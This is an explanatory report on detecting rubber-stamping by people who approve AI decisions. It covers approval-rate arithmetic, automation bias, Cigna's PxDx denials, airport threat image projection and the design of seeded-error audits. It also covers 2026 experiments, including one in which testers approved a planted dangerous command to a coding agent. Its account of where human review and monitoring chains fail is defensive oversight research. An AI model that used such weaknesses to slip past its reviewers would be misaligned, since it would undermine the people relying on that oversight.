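# Randomized spot audits to detect rubber-stamping in human review of AI decisions

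## What rubber-stamping is, and why approval records do not reveal it

Rubber-stamping means approving an AI system's proposed decision without examining the case closely enough to notice an error. It can happen wherever a person must approve or reject a proposed decision before it takes effect. Insurers, employers, police forces, welfare agencies and software companies all use some version of this arrangement, and they usually expect the reviewer to catch the system's mistakes.

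An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers catch the AI's mistakes usually looks first at the records it already has, such as the share of decisions they approved, how long they took, and which files they opened. These records can sometimes reveal that a review never happened, but they cannot show that a review was any good, mainly for arithmetic reasons.

### One desk, four outcomes

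A hypothetical benefits office has ten reviewers. An AI system reads each application for support and proposes to grant or refuse it. A reviewer sees the proposal next to the applicant's file and must either approve it or overturn it, which means rejecting or changing it. Each reviewer handles 1,000 AI decisions a month. The base rate of errors, the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong before any review, is 2%. That makes 20 wrong decisions per reviewer and 200 across the office each month, and nobody in the office knows which ones they are.

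Every case ends in one of four ways. For a careful reviewer, a month might look like this:

| | AI decision right (980) | AI decision wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves | Correct approval: about 970 | Missed error: 4 |
| Reviewer overturns | False alarm: about 10 | Caught error: 16 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong AI decisions that the reviewer overturns, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct AI decisions that the reviewer overturns, here about 10 of 980, or 1%. False alarms also do harm because each one replaces a correct decision with a wrong one.

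The approval rate, the share of all AI decisions that the reviewer lets through, combines the table's two columns. An ordinary log records only the row totals, about 974 approvals and 26 overturns. The office could split those totals between the columns only if it knew the right answer in every case, and then it would not need reviewers.

The row total for overturns follows from the other quantities:

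overturn rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

If an AI gets 2% of 1,000 monthly cases wrong, a careful reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions will overturn 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0258, or 2.58% of cases. A reviewer who reads nothing and overturns 2.58% of cases at random will have the same overturn rate in the approval records, on average. Random overturns fall equally on right and wrong decisions, so this reviewer catches only 2.58% of the errors and wrongly overturns 2.58% of the correct decisions. The careful reviewer stops 16 errors a month, while the random one stops about one every two months.

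Plenty of other combinations produce the same figure:

| Reviewer | Base rate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Overturn rate | Errors let through per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2% | 80% | 1% | 2.58% | 4 of 20 |
| Half-attentive | 2% | 31% | 2% | 2.58% | about 14 of 20 |
| Overturns at random | 2% | 2.58% | 2.58% | 2.58% | 19 or 20 of 20 |
| Working with a worse AI | 3% | 54% | 1% | 2.58% | about 14 of 30 |

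The overturn rate alone is not enough to work out the AI's error rate, the reviewers' catch rate and their false-alarm rate. Even if the office knew that exactly 2% of the AI's decisions were wrong, an overturn rate of 2.58% would fit any catch rate from zero to 100%, with the false-alarm rate falling from 2.63% to 0.59% as the catch rate rose.

Knowing the base rate of errors does help when a reviewer overturns very few decisions. Reviewers cannot catch more errors than the number of decisions they overturn, so their catch rate is at most the overturn rate divided by the base rate. Someone who overturns 5 cases in a month with 20 errors has caught at most a quarter of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build, defend and test software, addresses the extreme case, arguing that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured, non-zero error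 rate is not reviewing.

Over 1,000 cases, that conclusion is hard to dispute as a judgment of results, though a person could in principle read every page and still miss every error. It is much weaker over 50 cases, because at a 2% error rate a batch of 50 has about a 36% chance of containing no errors. The rule also requires someone to have measured the AI's error rate independently of the review under suspicion.

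Psychologists have a standard tool for this kind of tangle. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, meaning how well a person tells errors from correct outputs, from the criterion, meaning how much evidence the person wants before acting. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses it to look for patterns of error that overall performance figures conceal. The usual measure of sensitivity is

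d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The careful reviewer scores 0.84 − (−2.33), or about 3.2. The random one scores zero. The approval rate moves with both sensitivity and criterion, so a change in it may mean only that a reviewer has grown readier, or less ready, to press the button.

### Why people stop checking

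Few reviewers mean to click at random, but conscientious people can end up doing little better. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to research on aviation and describes later work that found the same tendency in medicine.

Rubber-stamping takes two forms, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a benefits reviewer approves a refusal even though the payslips in the file show that the applicant qualifies. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them to. This happens when the file mentions a dependent child, the AI does not flag it, and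 the reviewer never asks about the child.

An AI's suggestions can strongly influence even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions and made many of them wrong (12 of the last 40), so the drop may be a different size in a working clinic. But these radiologists had the image in front of them the whole time, so a log of which files they opened would have shown nothing wrong.

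Rubber-stamping can result from the working conditions employers create as well as from a reviewer's own bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax data with what welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices. Many employees processed the notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

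An approval rate near 100% is consistent with all of these explanations, but they call for very different remedies. Training reviewers to resist automation bias, for example, does not help if their manager forbids them to overturn the AI's decisions.

### High approval rates, and rising ones

Some of the best-documented approval figures now come from software development. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks permission before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

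Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many people approve reflexively, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The company was announcing an automatic check to replace the prompts, so it had a reason to favour the first explanation.

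Users may have rejected a larger share of plans than of command prompts because they paid more attention to plans, or because more of the plans were bad. A user with the skill of the careful benefits reviewer, an 80% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, could produce both rejection rates without reviewing plans any more carefully. By the formula, that user would reject 3% of prompts if about 2.5% of them deserved it, and 39% of plans if about 48% did. Nearly half is a lot of bad plans, but a plan can fail in ways that a routine command cannot, for instance by solving the wrong problem. The two rejection rates alone can't settle which explanation is right, so Anthropic needed an experiment to learn more. In it, 1,053 paid testers each encountered a single dangerous command, and most of them approved it.

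The 97% approval rate also covers only actions for which users saw a prompt. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and actions allowed this way produce no prompt.

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats that as grounds for asking whether the officers exercised their own judgment, but the figure can't answer the question. Officers would agree with the system at that rate if they checked carefully and it was right 95% of the time, or if they checked nothing and changed one rating in twenty.

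A rising approval rate might seem stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than a high one, because it compares reviewers with their own past. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half of the reviewers' records to 36.8% in the late half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everybody.

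Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, and the fall in comments is some evidence for it. But they did not measure the quality of the AI's code, and all four agents they compared received updates during the year. Better code gets more approvals and needs fewer comments, so a fall in the base rate of errors looks the same in the log as a reviewer losing interest.

Interviews also give some reason to suspect fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and skipping review when deadlines pressed. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The interviews show that some approvals are given without real review, but not how many.

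### Time per case, and what Cigna's records proved

Time is the only signal in approval records that can be conclusive. The best-known example is PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in March 2023. A computer compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and turned down the mismatches. PxDx applied a list of rules and was far simpler than today's AI, but its review step had the same structure. Company doctors had to sign the denials, and they signed them in batches.

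Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor described processing 50 claims in ten seconds. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

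An average of 1.2 seconds per claim could include a few careful reviews, but at most 2% of the claims can have had a full minute, because those alone would use up all the review time. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which is about 40 hours of work at the average pace.

Cigna had a log that could have exposed the missing review, but used it to track productivity. Each month it sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

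Patient complaints would not have exposed it either. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. One patient appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, but a second Cigna doctor upheld it, and the patient won only when the case reached an outside reviewer. A low rate of successful appeals is therefore a poor measure of how many of the original decisions were wrong.

The lawsuits over PxDx are ongoing. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a class action proceed and dismissed the claims for denied benefits, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). The judge also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

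In August 2026 the case was still in discovery, when the sides exchange evidence. Two named plaintiffs remained, and a parallel suit was under way in Connecticut. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes that arguments over class certification run from October 2026 to March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027.

Most logged times are much longer than 1.2 seconds, and those prove very little about whether the reviewer read the file. A later ProPublica story, reposted by the doctors' advocacy group PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for a prior authorization, the insurer's advance approval of an expensive treatment. Medical directors complained to a colleague that they could not do those cases well in four minutes, though others may have been able to. A reviewer could spend those four minutes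 reading a short file, or could leave it open, answer an email and then click.

Logs may not show how long reviewers spend reading. In the GitHub data, the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours while approvals rose and comments fell. Yu and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to requests waiting longer in the queue. A manager who mistook this interval for reading time would conclude that reviewers had become much more thorough.

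### Opened files, and differences between reviewers

Like a record of time spent, a record of which documents a reviewer opened can show that a check was missed but cannot confirm that one took place. If the decisive evidence is in a payslip that the reviewer never opened, and they could not have seen that evidence elsewhere, then they did not check the decision. If they did open the payslip, the record shows only that they clicked on it, and they may not have read it.

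Even a careful reviewer sometimes lacks the information needed to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle users' files, notes that approval prompts show a command but not what it will do to the files. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Studying the prompt for longer would not give the user better grounds for the decision.

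Comparing reviewers with one another does not reliably reveal rubber-stamping, because their overturn counts also vary with chance and the cases they handle. Suppose all ten people in the benefits office work exactly like the careful reviewer. Chance alone will typically spread their monthly overturns from about 18 to 34. If one of them also handles the self-employed applicants, whose cases the AI gets wrong more often, the gap widens even though all ten are equally diligent. If all ten rubber-stamp, their counts will be similar, so comparing them will not expose the problem.

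The same person may review some cases carefully and barely look at others. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at employers who use automated tools to score job applicants. Most said the tools only supported decisions, since hiring managers had to review the scores and pick candidates by hand. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

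In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as rubber-stamped, which has consequences under data-protection law, even though the greens got a real review. Mistakes among the reds are also the least likely to surface later, because nobody interviews the rejected candidates.

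Programmers show a similar split. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a file, without a close look. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but respondents had no obvious reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

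Average review times hide this kind of pattern. A benefits reviewer who spends four minutes on each of 300 proposed grants and no time on 700 proposed refusals averages 72 seconds a case. That looks respectable even though 700 applicants got no review. An office that relies on its logs should at least break them down by what the AI proposed.

### What would count as proof

Logs can sometimes show that a review was inadequate. If an experienced reader needs 40 seconds to read the shortest file in the benefits office, a reviewer who decides in five seconds has not reviewed the file, unless they had already read it on another screen or earlier in the day. The same is true if they never opened a document that was decisive for the case. If a reviewer approves a thousand decisions in a row from an AI known to be wrong 2% of the time, they are catching none of its errors, whatever the reason.

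No log can clear a reviewer of rubber-stamping. A good reviewer must not only read the file but also overturn the wrong decisions and leave the right ones alone, and the log does not record which decisions were wrong. Reviewers who learn the thresholds can also meet them easily by opening every file, waiting 45 seconds, and overturning about 26 cases a month.

To estimate a catch rate, the office needs answers from outside the log, and there are three established ways to get them. It can deliberately put wrong AI decisions, called seeded errors, in the queue and count how many the reviewer overturns. It can re-review a random sample of finished decisions to look for errors the reviewer let through. Or it can get a blind second opinion from someone who has seen neither the AI's answer nor the reviewer's, and compare how often people reach the AI's conclusion with and without its help.

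## Planting known errors in the review queue

An organisation that plants an error in the queue already knows the right answer, so it can score the reviewer's response. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way since at least 2000, and most of the evidence on how well the method works comes from airport screening.

### How airports plant fictional weapons

Airports call their version threat image projection. Software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* described the American system in 2000, when the Federal Aviation Administration was starting to install it with a library of nearly 2,400 images. A screener who spots a weapon presses a button, and the machine shows whether the weapon is fictional. If it isn't, staff treat the bag as a real threat. If the screener lets a fictional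 weapon through, the conveyor belt stops and a message tells them what they missed and directs them to search the bag.

Fictional threats are projected into the images of roughly 1% to 4% of passenger bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. At the airport they studied, a screener who caught one had to examine the bag again with the fictional item removed, because the passenger's belongings still needed checking.

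The system records every hit and miss, and screeners are usually scored on their hit rate, the airport equivalent of a catch rate. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to take remedial training and pass an image-interpretation test before they screen again (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

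Screeners of checked luggage often work out of sight of the passengers, so the software can show them a complete, ready-made image of a bag that doesn't exist. This wouldn't work at a cabin checkpoint, where the screener can see the real bag on the belt. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes an image library built from 64 bombs chosen by police experts, with each bomb appearing in eight bags of varying difficulty. The library also included the same bags without the bombs, which let the researchers count false alarms.

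### Setting up the test in an office

The benefits office could copy much of this, starting by building a library of wrong decisions. The best examples are mistakes the AI has really made. Appeals and complaints reveal some of these, but not the errors that nobody contested. The office can fill the gaps by adding errors to correct decisions, for example by counting a one-off payment as monthly income.

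Two experienced assessors then work out the right answer to each case separately, without seeing the AI's proposal. The office keeps the case only if they agree, and uses their shared conclusion as the reference answer for scoring reviewers. If the assessors disagree, a reviewer may have a good reason to approve the AI's decision. The library also needs some correct decisions, checked in the same way, to measure false alarms.

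The office can plant errors in live applications or in closed cases. In a live application, it replaces the AI's correct proposal with a wrong one. The file is completely realistic, but someone has to establish the right answer before the reviewer sees it, and a real applicant waits in the meantime. To reuse a closed case, the office changes the names and dates. Experts can take as long as they like to establish the right answer, but a reviewer who telephones the applicant or looks them up in another database will find that there is no such person.

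Software should insert the planted cases at random times and assign them to reviewers at random. A supervisor who places them by hand may pick quiet mornings or reviewers already under suspicion.

If an automated filter sits in front of the reviewers, the office must also decide whether to plant the errors before or after it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a proposal for tracking how far AI developers have handed their internal checking to AI, would send seeded flaws through the whole chain and count the share that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. That share is a fair test of the whole chain, but on its own it is a poor measure of the reviewers, because they may never see a flaw that the monitors fail to flag. To measure the reviewers' catch rate, the office has to put seeded errors directly in their queue. According to the proposal, nobody has yet run a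 comparable test of the people downstream of such monitors, at least not publicly.

When the reviewer decides, the software records the decision, the time taken, the documents opened and the reviewer's reason. The reason matters because reviewers sometimes overturn a planted refusal without finding the error in it, for example because they misread the applicant's postcode.

A planted refusal must never reach an applicant, so the software holds every planted case as soon as the reviewer submits a decision, before it can trigger a letter, a payment or a change to anyone's record. It also keeps planted cases out of the office's statistics and the training data for the next version of the AI. If the office planted the error in a live application, that application goes back into the queue with the AI's original proposal so that somebody makes a real decision about it.

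Then the office tells the reviewer that the case was a test and whether they passed. Airports do this immediately, while the image is fresh in the screener's mind. In an office, prompt feedback also helps prevent a reviewer who caught the error from warning colleagues about a fault that the AI doesn't have.

### Scoring catches and false alarms

A reviewer who overturned every decision would have a perfect catch rate, so the office has to count false alarms as well. Hofer and Schwaninger found that 333 cabin screeners varied in how often they raised the alarm when the software had projected nothing, from 0% to 19%.

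Suppose two benefits reviewers both catch 80% of the planted errors, but one wrongly overturns 1% of correct decisions and the other 15%. Out of 980 correct decisions, the first would overturn about 10 and the second 147. Their d′ scores, which measure how well they tell wrong decisions from right ones, are 3.2 and 1.9.

Overturns of ordinary cases are a poor measure of false alarms, because some of them correct real errors. Airport screening has the same problem. Hofer and Schwaninger point out that a cabin baggage screener who finds a real weapon is recorded as having raised an alarm with no projected threat on the screen. Planted correct decisions avoid this problem, because the office already knows that the reviewer should not overturn them.

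With a catch rate and a false-alarm rate in hand, the office can rearrange the formula for the overturn rate and estimate how often the AI is wrong:

base rate = (overturn rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the careful reviewer, who overturns 2.58% of cases, that gives (0.0258 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.02, the correct 2%. But the calculation is accurate only if reviewers catch seeds as often as real errors. If they catch 80% of the seeds and only 50% of the real errors, the AI's true error rate is 3.2%. About 16 errors per reviewer then get through each month, while the office believes only 4 do.

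### Seeds that look fake, and seeds that are too easy

Seeds can differ from real errors in ways that reviewers notice. In the 2022 study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 professional screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport. They judged that 24% contained artifacts (visible flaws left by the projection) and 26% showed unrealistic scenes. Overall, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems.

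In some of the flawed images, the threat seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. Screeners interviewed beforehand gave the example of a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Of the images showing loose items in a tray, 65% had an artifact or an unrealistic scene, compared with 8% of the images of bags and suitcases.

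If screeners were catching fictional bombs by spotting bad image editing, their hit rates would be a poor measure of how well they detect real bombs. To test for this, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other screeners search the same images, mixed with images that contained no threat. The researchers analysed the results with a path model, a statistical method that estimates how several linked factors each affect an outcome.

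Threats lying at an odd angle were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers suggest that an odd angle draws attention before the viewer has identified the object, whereas a viewer must find a bomb before noticing that it passes through a shoe. The overall effect was small. They estimate that without the misaligned threats, the airport's miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%.

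Bags with little clutter distorted the score far more. The detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points when the researchers left out those images, and a real attacker would presumably choose a cluttered bag. The estimates depend on the model's causal assumptions, because the researchers used existing images and did not vary the flaws themselves.

For the benefits office, the equivalent artifact might be a case number out of sequence or a payslip dated after the application. Those are worth removing, but the airport results suggest that the choice of files in which to plant errors matters at least as much. If the AI makes most of its mistakes on 40-page files, planting errors in two-page files will make reviewers seem better at catching its mistakes than they are.

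Good errors are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in scientific papers, ten to a paper. The first attempts were so basic that the AI models caught them immediately. Good errors often required deleting text, so that the reviewer had to notice what was missing. An office that only inserts false statements will not test whether its reviewers catch the omission errors described earlier, such as a dependent child whom the AI fails to mention.

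Planted errors can also be too hard. Experts asked to invent errors may make them so difficult that careful reviewers would miss them and look negligent. The best protection is to compare reviewers' scores on planted errors with their performance on something closer to the real task. Airports do this with covert tests, in which recruits try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

Buser and colleagues matched 1,184 covert tests with the same screeners' scores on projected threats. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the projected ones. The scores were therefore useful for comparing screeners but overestimated how many real threats screeners would stop.

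Reviewers may also learn to recognize the images in the library. The average hit rate at this airport rose over the four years of the study, although the airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

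A benefits case is probably easier to remember than an X-ray, because it has a story. An office that plants ten errors a month for each of its ten reviewers, and never repeats one, needs 1,200 errors a year. Giving all ten reviewers the same errors reduces that to 120, but the reviewers could tell each other about them.

### Judging one person

A single reviewer's score depends heavily on luck until the reviewer has seen many planted errors. Hofer and Schwaninger tested this by comparing each screener's hit rates on odd and even days. If the scores reflected stable differences between people, the two rates should have correlated strongly. Among the cabin screeners, the correlation was 0.19 for one month of data and only 0.33 for seven months. Among 74 screeners of checked luggage, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16.

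Part of the difference came from the images. The cabin library was so easy that nearly everyone scored close to the top, and their scores differed mostly by chance. The checked-luggage library was harder, and it showed each bomb in fixed bags at a fixed position, so difficulty varied less from one draw to the next. Hofer and Schwaninger advise pooling data over time before judging individuals, and using a large library with a representative range of difficulty.

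Buser and colleagues used about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 cabin screeners to measure reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For scores with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 projected threats per screener.

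At ten seeds a month, a benefits reviewer would reach 100 in ten months and 214 in nearly two years. An office whose reviewers differ more than these screeners did would need fewer, because larger differences take fewer seeds to detect. Even so, one month's ten seeds are too few to judge one reviewer. Pooled across all ten reviewers, a month gives 100 seeds, a reasonable start on finding out whether the office as a whole is checking anything. A later section covers the sample sizes.

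### Why planting errors changes the reviewer

People miss more targets when targets are rare, a pattern that psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage search. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the bags did.

Experienced professionals show the same effect at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work. They added the cases over nine months so that cancer would not become noticeably more common. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. In a later session where half the cases had cancer, radiologists missed 12% of the same cancers.

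People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

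Planting errors makes errors less rare, which can distort the measurement. If an office adds ten planted errors to 1,000 benefits cases that already contain 20, the error share rises from 2% to about 3%. The reviewer may respond by lowering their threshold for flagging a case, and the office will then be measuring a more vigilant reviewer than it had before. Airports welcome this effect, and project images of threats onto X-ray scans partly to keep screeners alert.

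A rise of one percentage point in the error share probably has little effect through frequency alone. The experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed compared conditions 25 to 48 points apart, and smaller gaps went with smaller shifts. Planting more errors would produce results sooner, but it would also raise the error share further. At 40 a month for each reviewer, the office would reach 100 per reviewer in about ten weeks, with an error share of almost 6%.

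Greater vigilance can also bring more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports two experiments that compared ordinary double reading with a system in which one person read each image and planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers, who knew about the planted targets, found more of the real ones. But in the experiment with more realistic tumours, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and the volunteers were no better at telling tumours from background.

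Pooling several people's judgments doesn't remove the effect either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that as targets became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose for groups as well as for individuals. In one condition where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling more people's judgments did not lower the miss rate.

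In the benefits office, false alarms could easily outweigh the gains. If seeding raises a reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 90% but also raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%, the reviewer will stop two more real errors a month and overturn about ten more correct decisions.

The extra vigilance may not last. Chen and Howe cite earlier experiments in which the effect of a burst of frequent targets wore off within a few dozen trials. An office that plants errors for one month a year could therefore get a higher score than its reviewers would earn in the other eleven.

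Planted errors may not help reviewers catch other kinds of error. In one experiment that Chen and Howe review, including a water bottle as a target in 44% of trials did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If every planted error in the benefits office involves miscounted income, reviewers may get very good at checking income and no better at noticing that a child has been left out. Their score would then measure only how well they catch income errors.

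Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards caution was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A benefits reviewer would get feedback only on planted cases, many of them errors, which could have the opposite effect and make errors seem more common than they are. Telling reviewers about the planted correct decisions as well should at least soften that impression.

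### Four explanations of a miss

A reviewer may approve a seeded error for several reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy. They may not have looked at the evidence, or they may have looked and missed the problem. They may have seen all the evidence but not known the rule that made the decision wrong. Or they may have recognised the error and approved it anyway because overturning the AI causes trouble, as it could for Poland's employment advisers.

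Planted errors of graded difficulty help to tell these apart. Suppose the income limit is higher for households with a child, and the AI wrongly refuses a parent by applying the limit for a single adult. In a blatant version, the child's name is on the first page of the application form. In a moderate version, the child appears only in a tenancy agreement further on. In a subtle version, the only sign of the child is a regular payment to a nursery in the bank statements. The reviewer needs to know the same rule in all three versions, so only the difficulty of finding the error changes.

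| Explanation | Likely pattern of misses | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Did not look | Misses at all three grades | The log shows that the reviewer never opened the decisive document |
| Looked and did not see | Few misses on blatant seeds, many on subtle ones | The reviewer finds the error when told which page to read |
| Lacked the knowledge | Misses at all three grades, but only on seeds that turn on one rule | The reviewer gets the same case wrong in an untimed test |
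| Saw it but did not dare to overturn | Misses at all three grades, perhaps only for certain managers or types of case | The reviewer names the error when asked in confidence |

The grades mainly identify reviewers who look but sometimes miss errors. Misses at every grade could come from any of the other three causes, so the office also has to vary the rules its seeded errors test and talk to people. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the catch rate on seeded faults when reviewers work unaided, to check competence, and tracking a catch rate over time, to check vigilance. A reviewer who finds 90% of the errors unaided but 40% in the queue knows the rules well enough. The cause must be how they work when they can see the AI's answer, or what happens to people who overturn it.

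Asking reviewers how carefully they checked is less useful than planting known errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced silent defects, faults with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident. The researchers tracked participants' gaze and actions and found that many had checked something. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and some misread evidence of it.

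A reviewer who misses a blatant planted error may still have looked at it. In 2013, Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report seeing it, though eye-tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at the place where it was.

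Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of the research, describes the gorilla study as perhaps the best-known example in radiology. The radiologists who missed the gorilla were examining the scans, so it would be unfair to accuse them of rubber-stamping. They were looking for small white spots, which the gorilla did not resemble.

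Even a diligent reviewer can miss a blatant planted error while concentrating on something else. For example, a reviewer absorbed in the payslips may approve an application from someone aged 212. It is better to plant an error that the job explicitly requires the reviewer to check for, such as a refusal for missing payslips when the payslips are on the first page. Even then, someone who read the file could miss a single error through a lapse. Before drawing a conclusion, the office should look at which documents the reviewer opened, give them the same file again and ask them to explain the decision.

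## What planted-error experiments show about people who review AI

Someone who reviews an AI's work sees a finished answer and has to decide whether to trust it, unlike an airport screener, who searches an image without help. Several experiments published in 2026 tested such reviewers with planted errors, including dangerous commands, unfair grades, wrong diagnoses and faulty code. Reviewers missed many of the errors in every experiment. Catch rates ranged from 14% to 76%, and much of that range probably comes from differences between the tests.

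### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran one of the largest experiments before it made an automatic check the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

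The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier, the program that does the automatic checking, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
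| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Tester and classifier disagreed about 806 commands, and the classifier was right about 800 of them. Luck can't explain a split like that.

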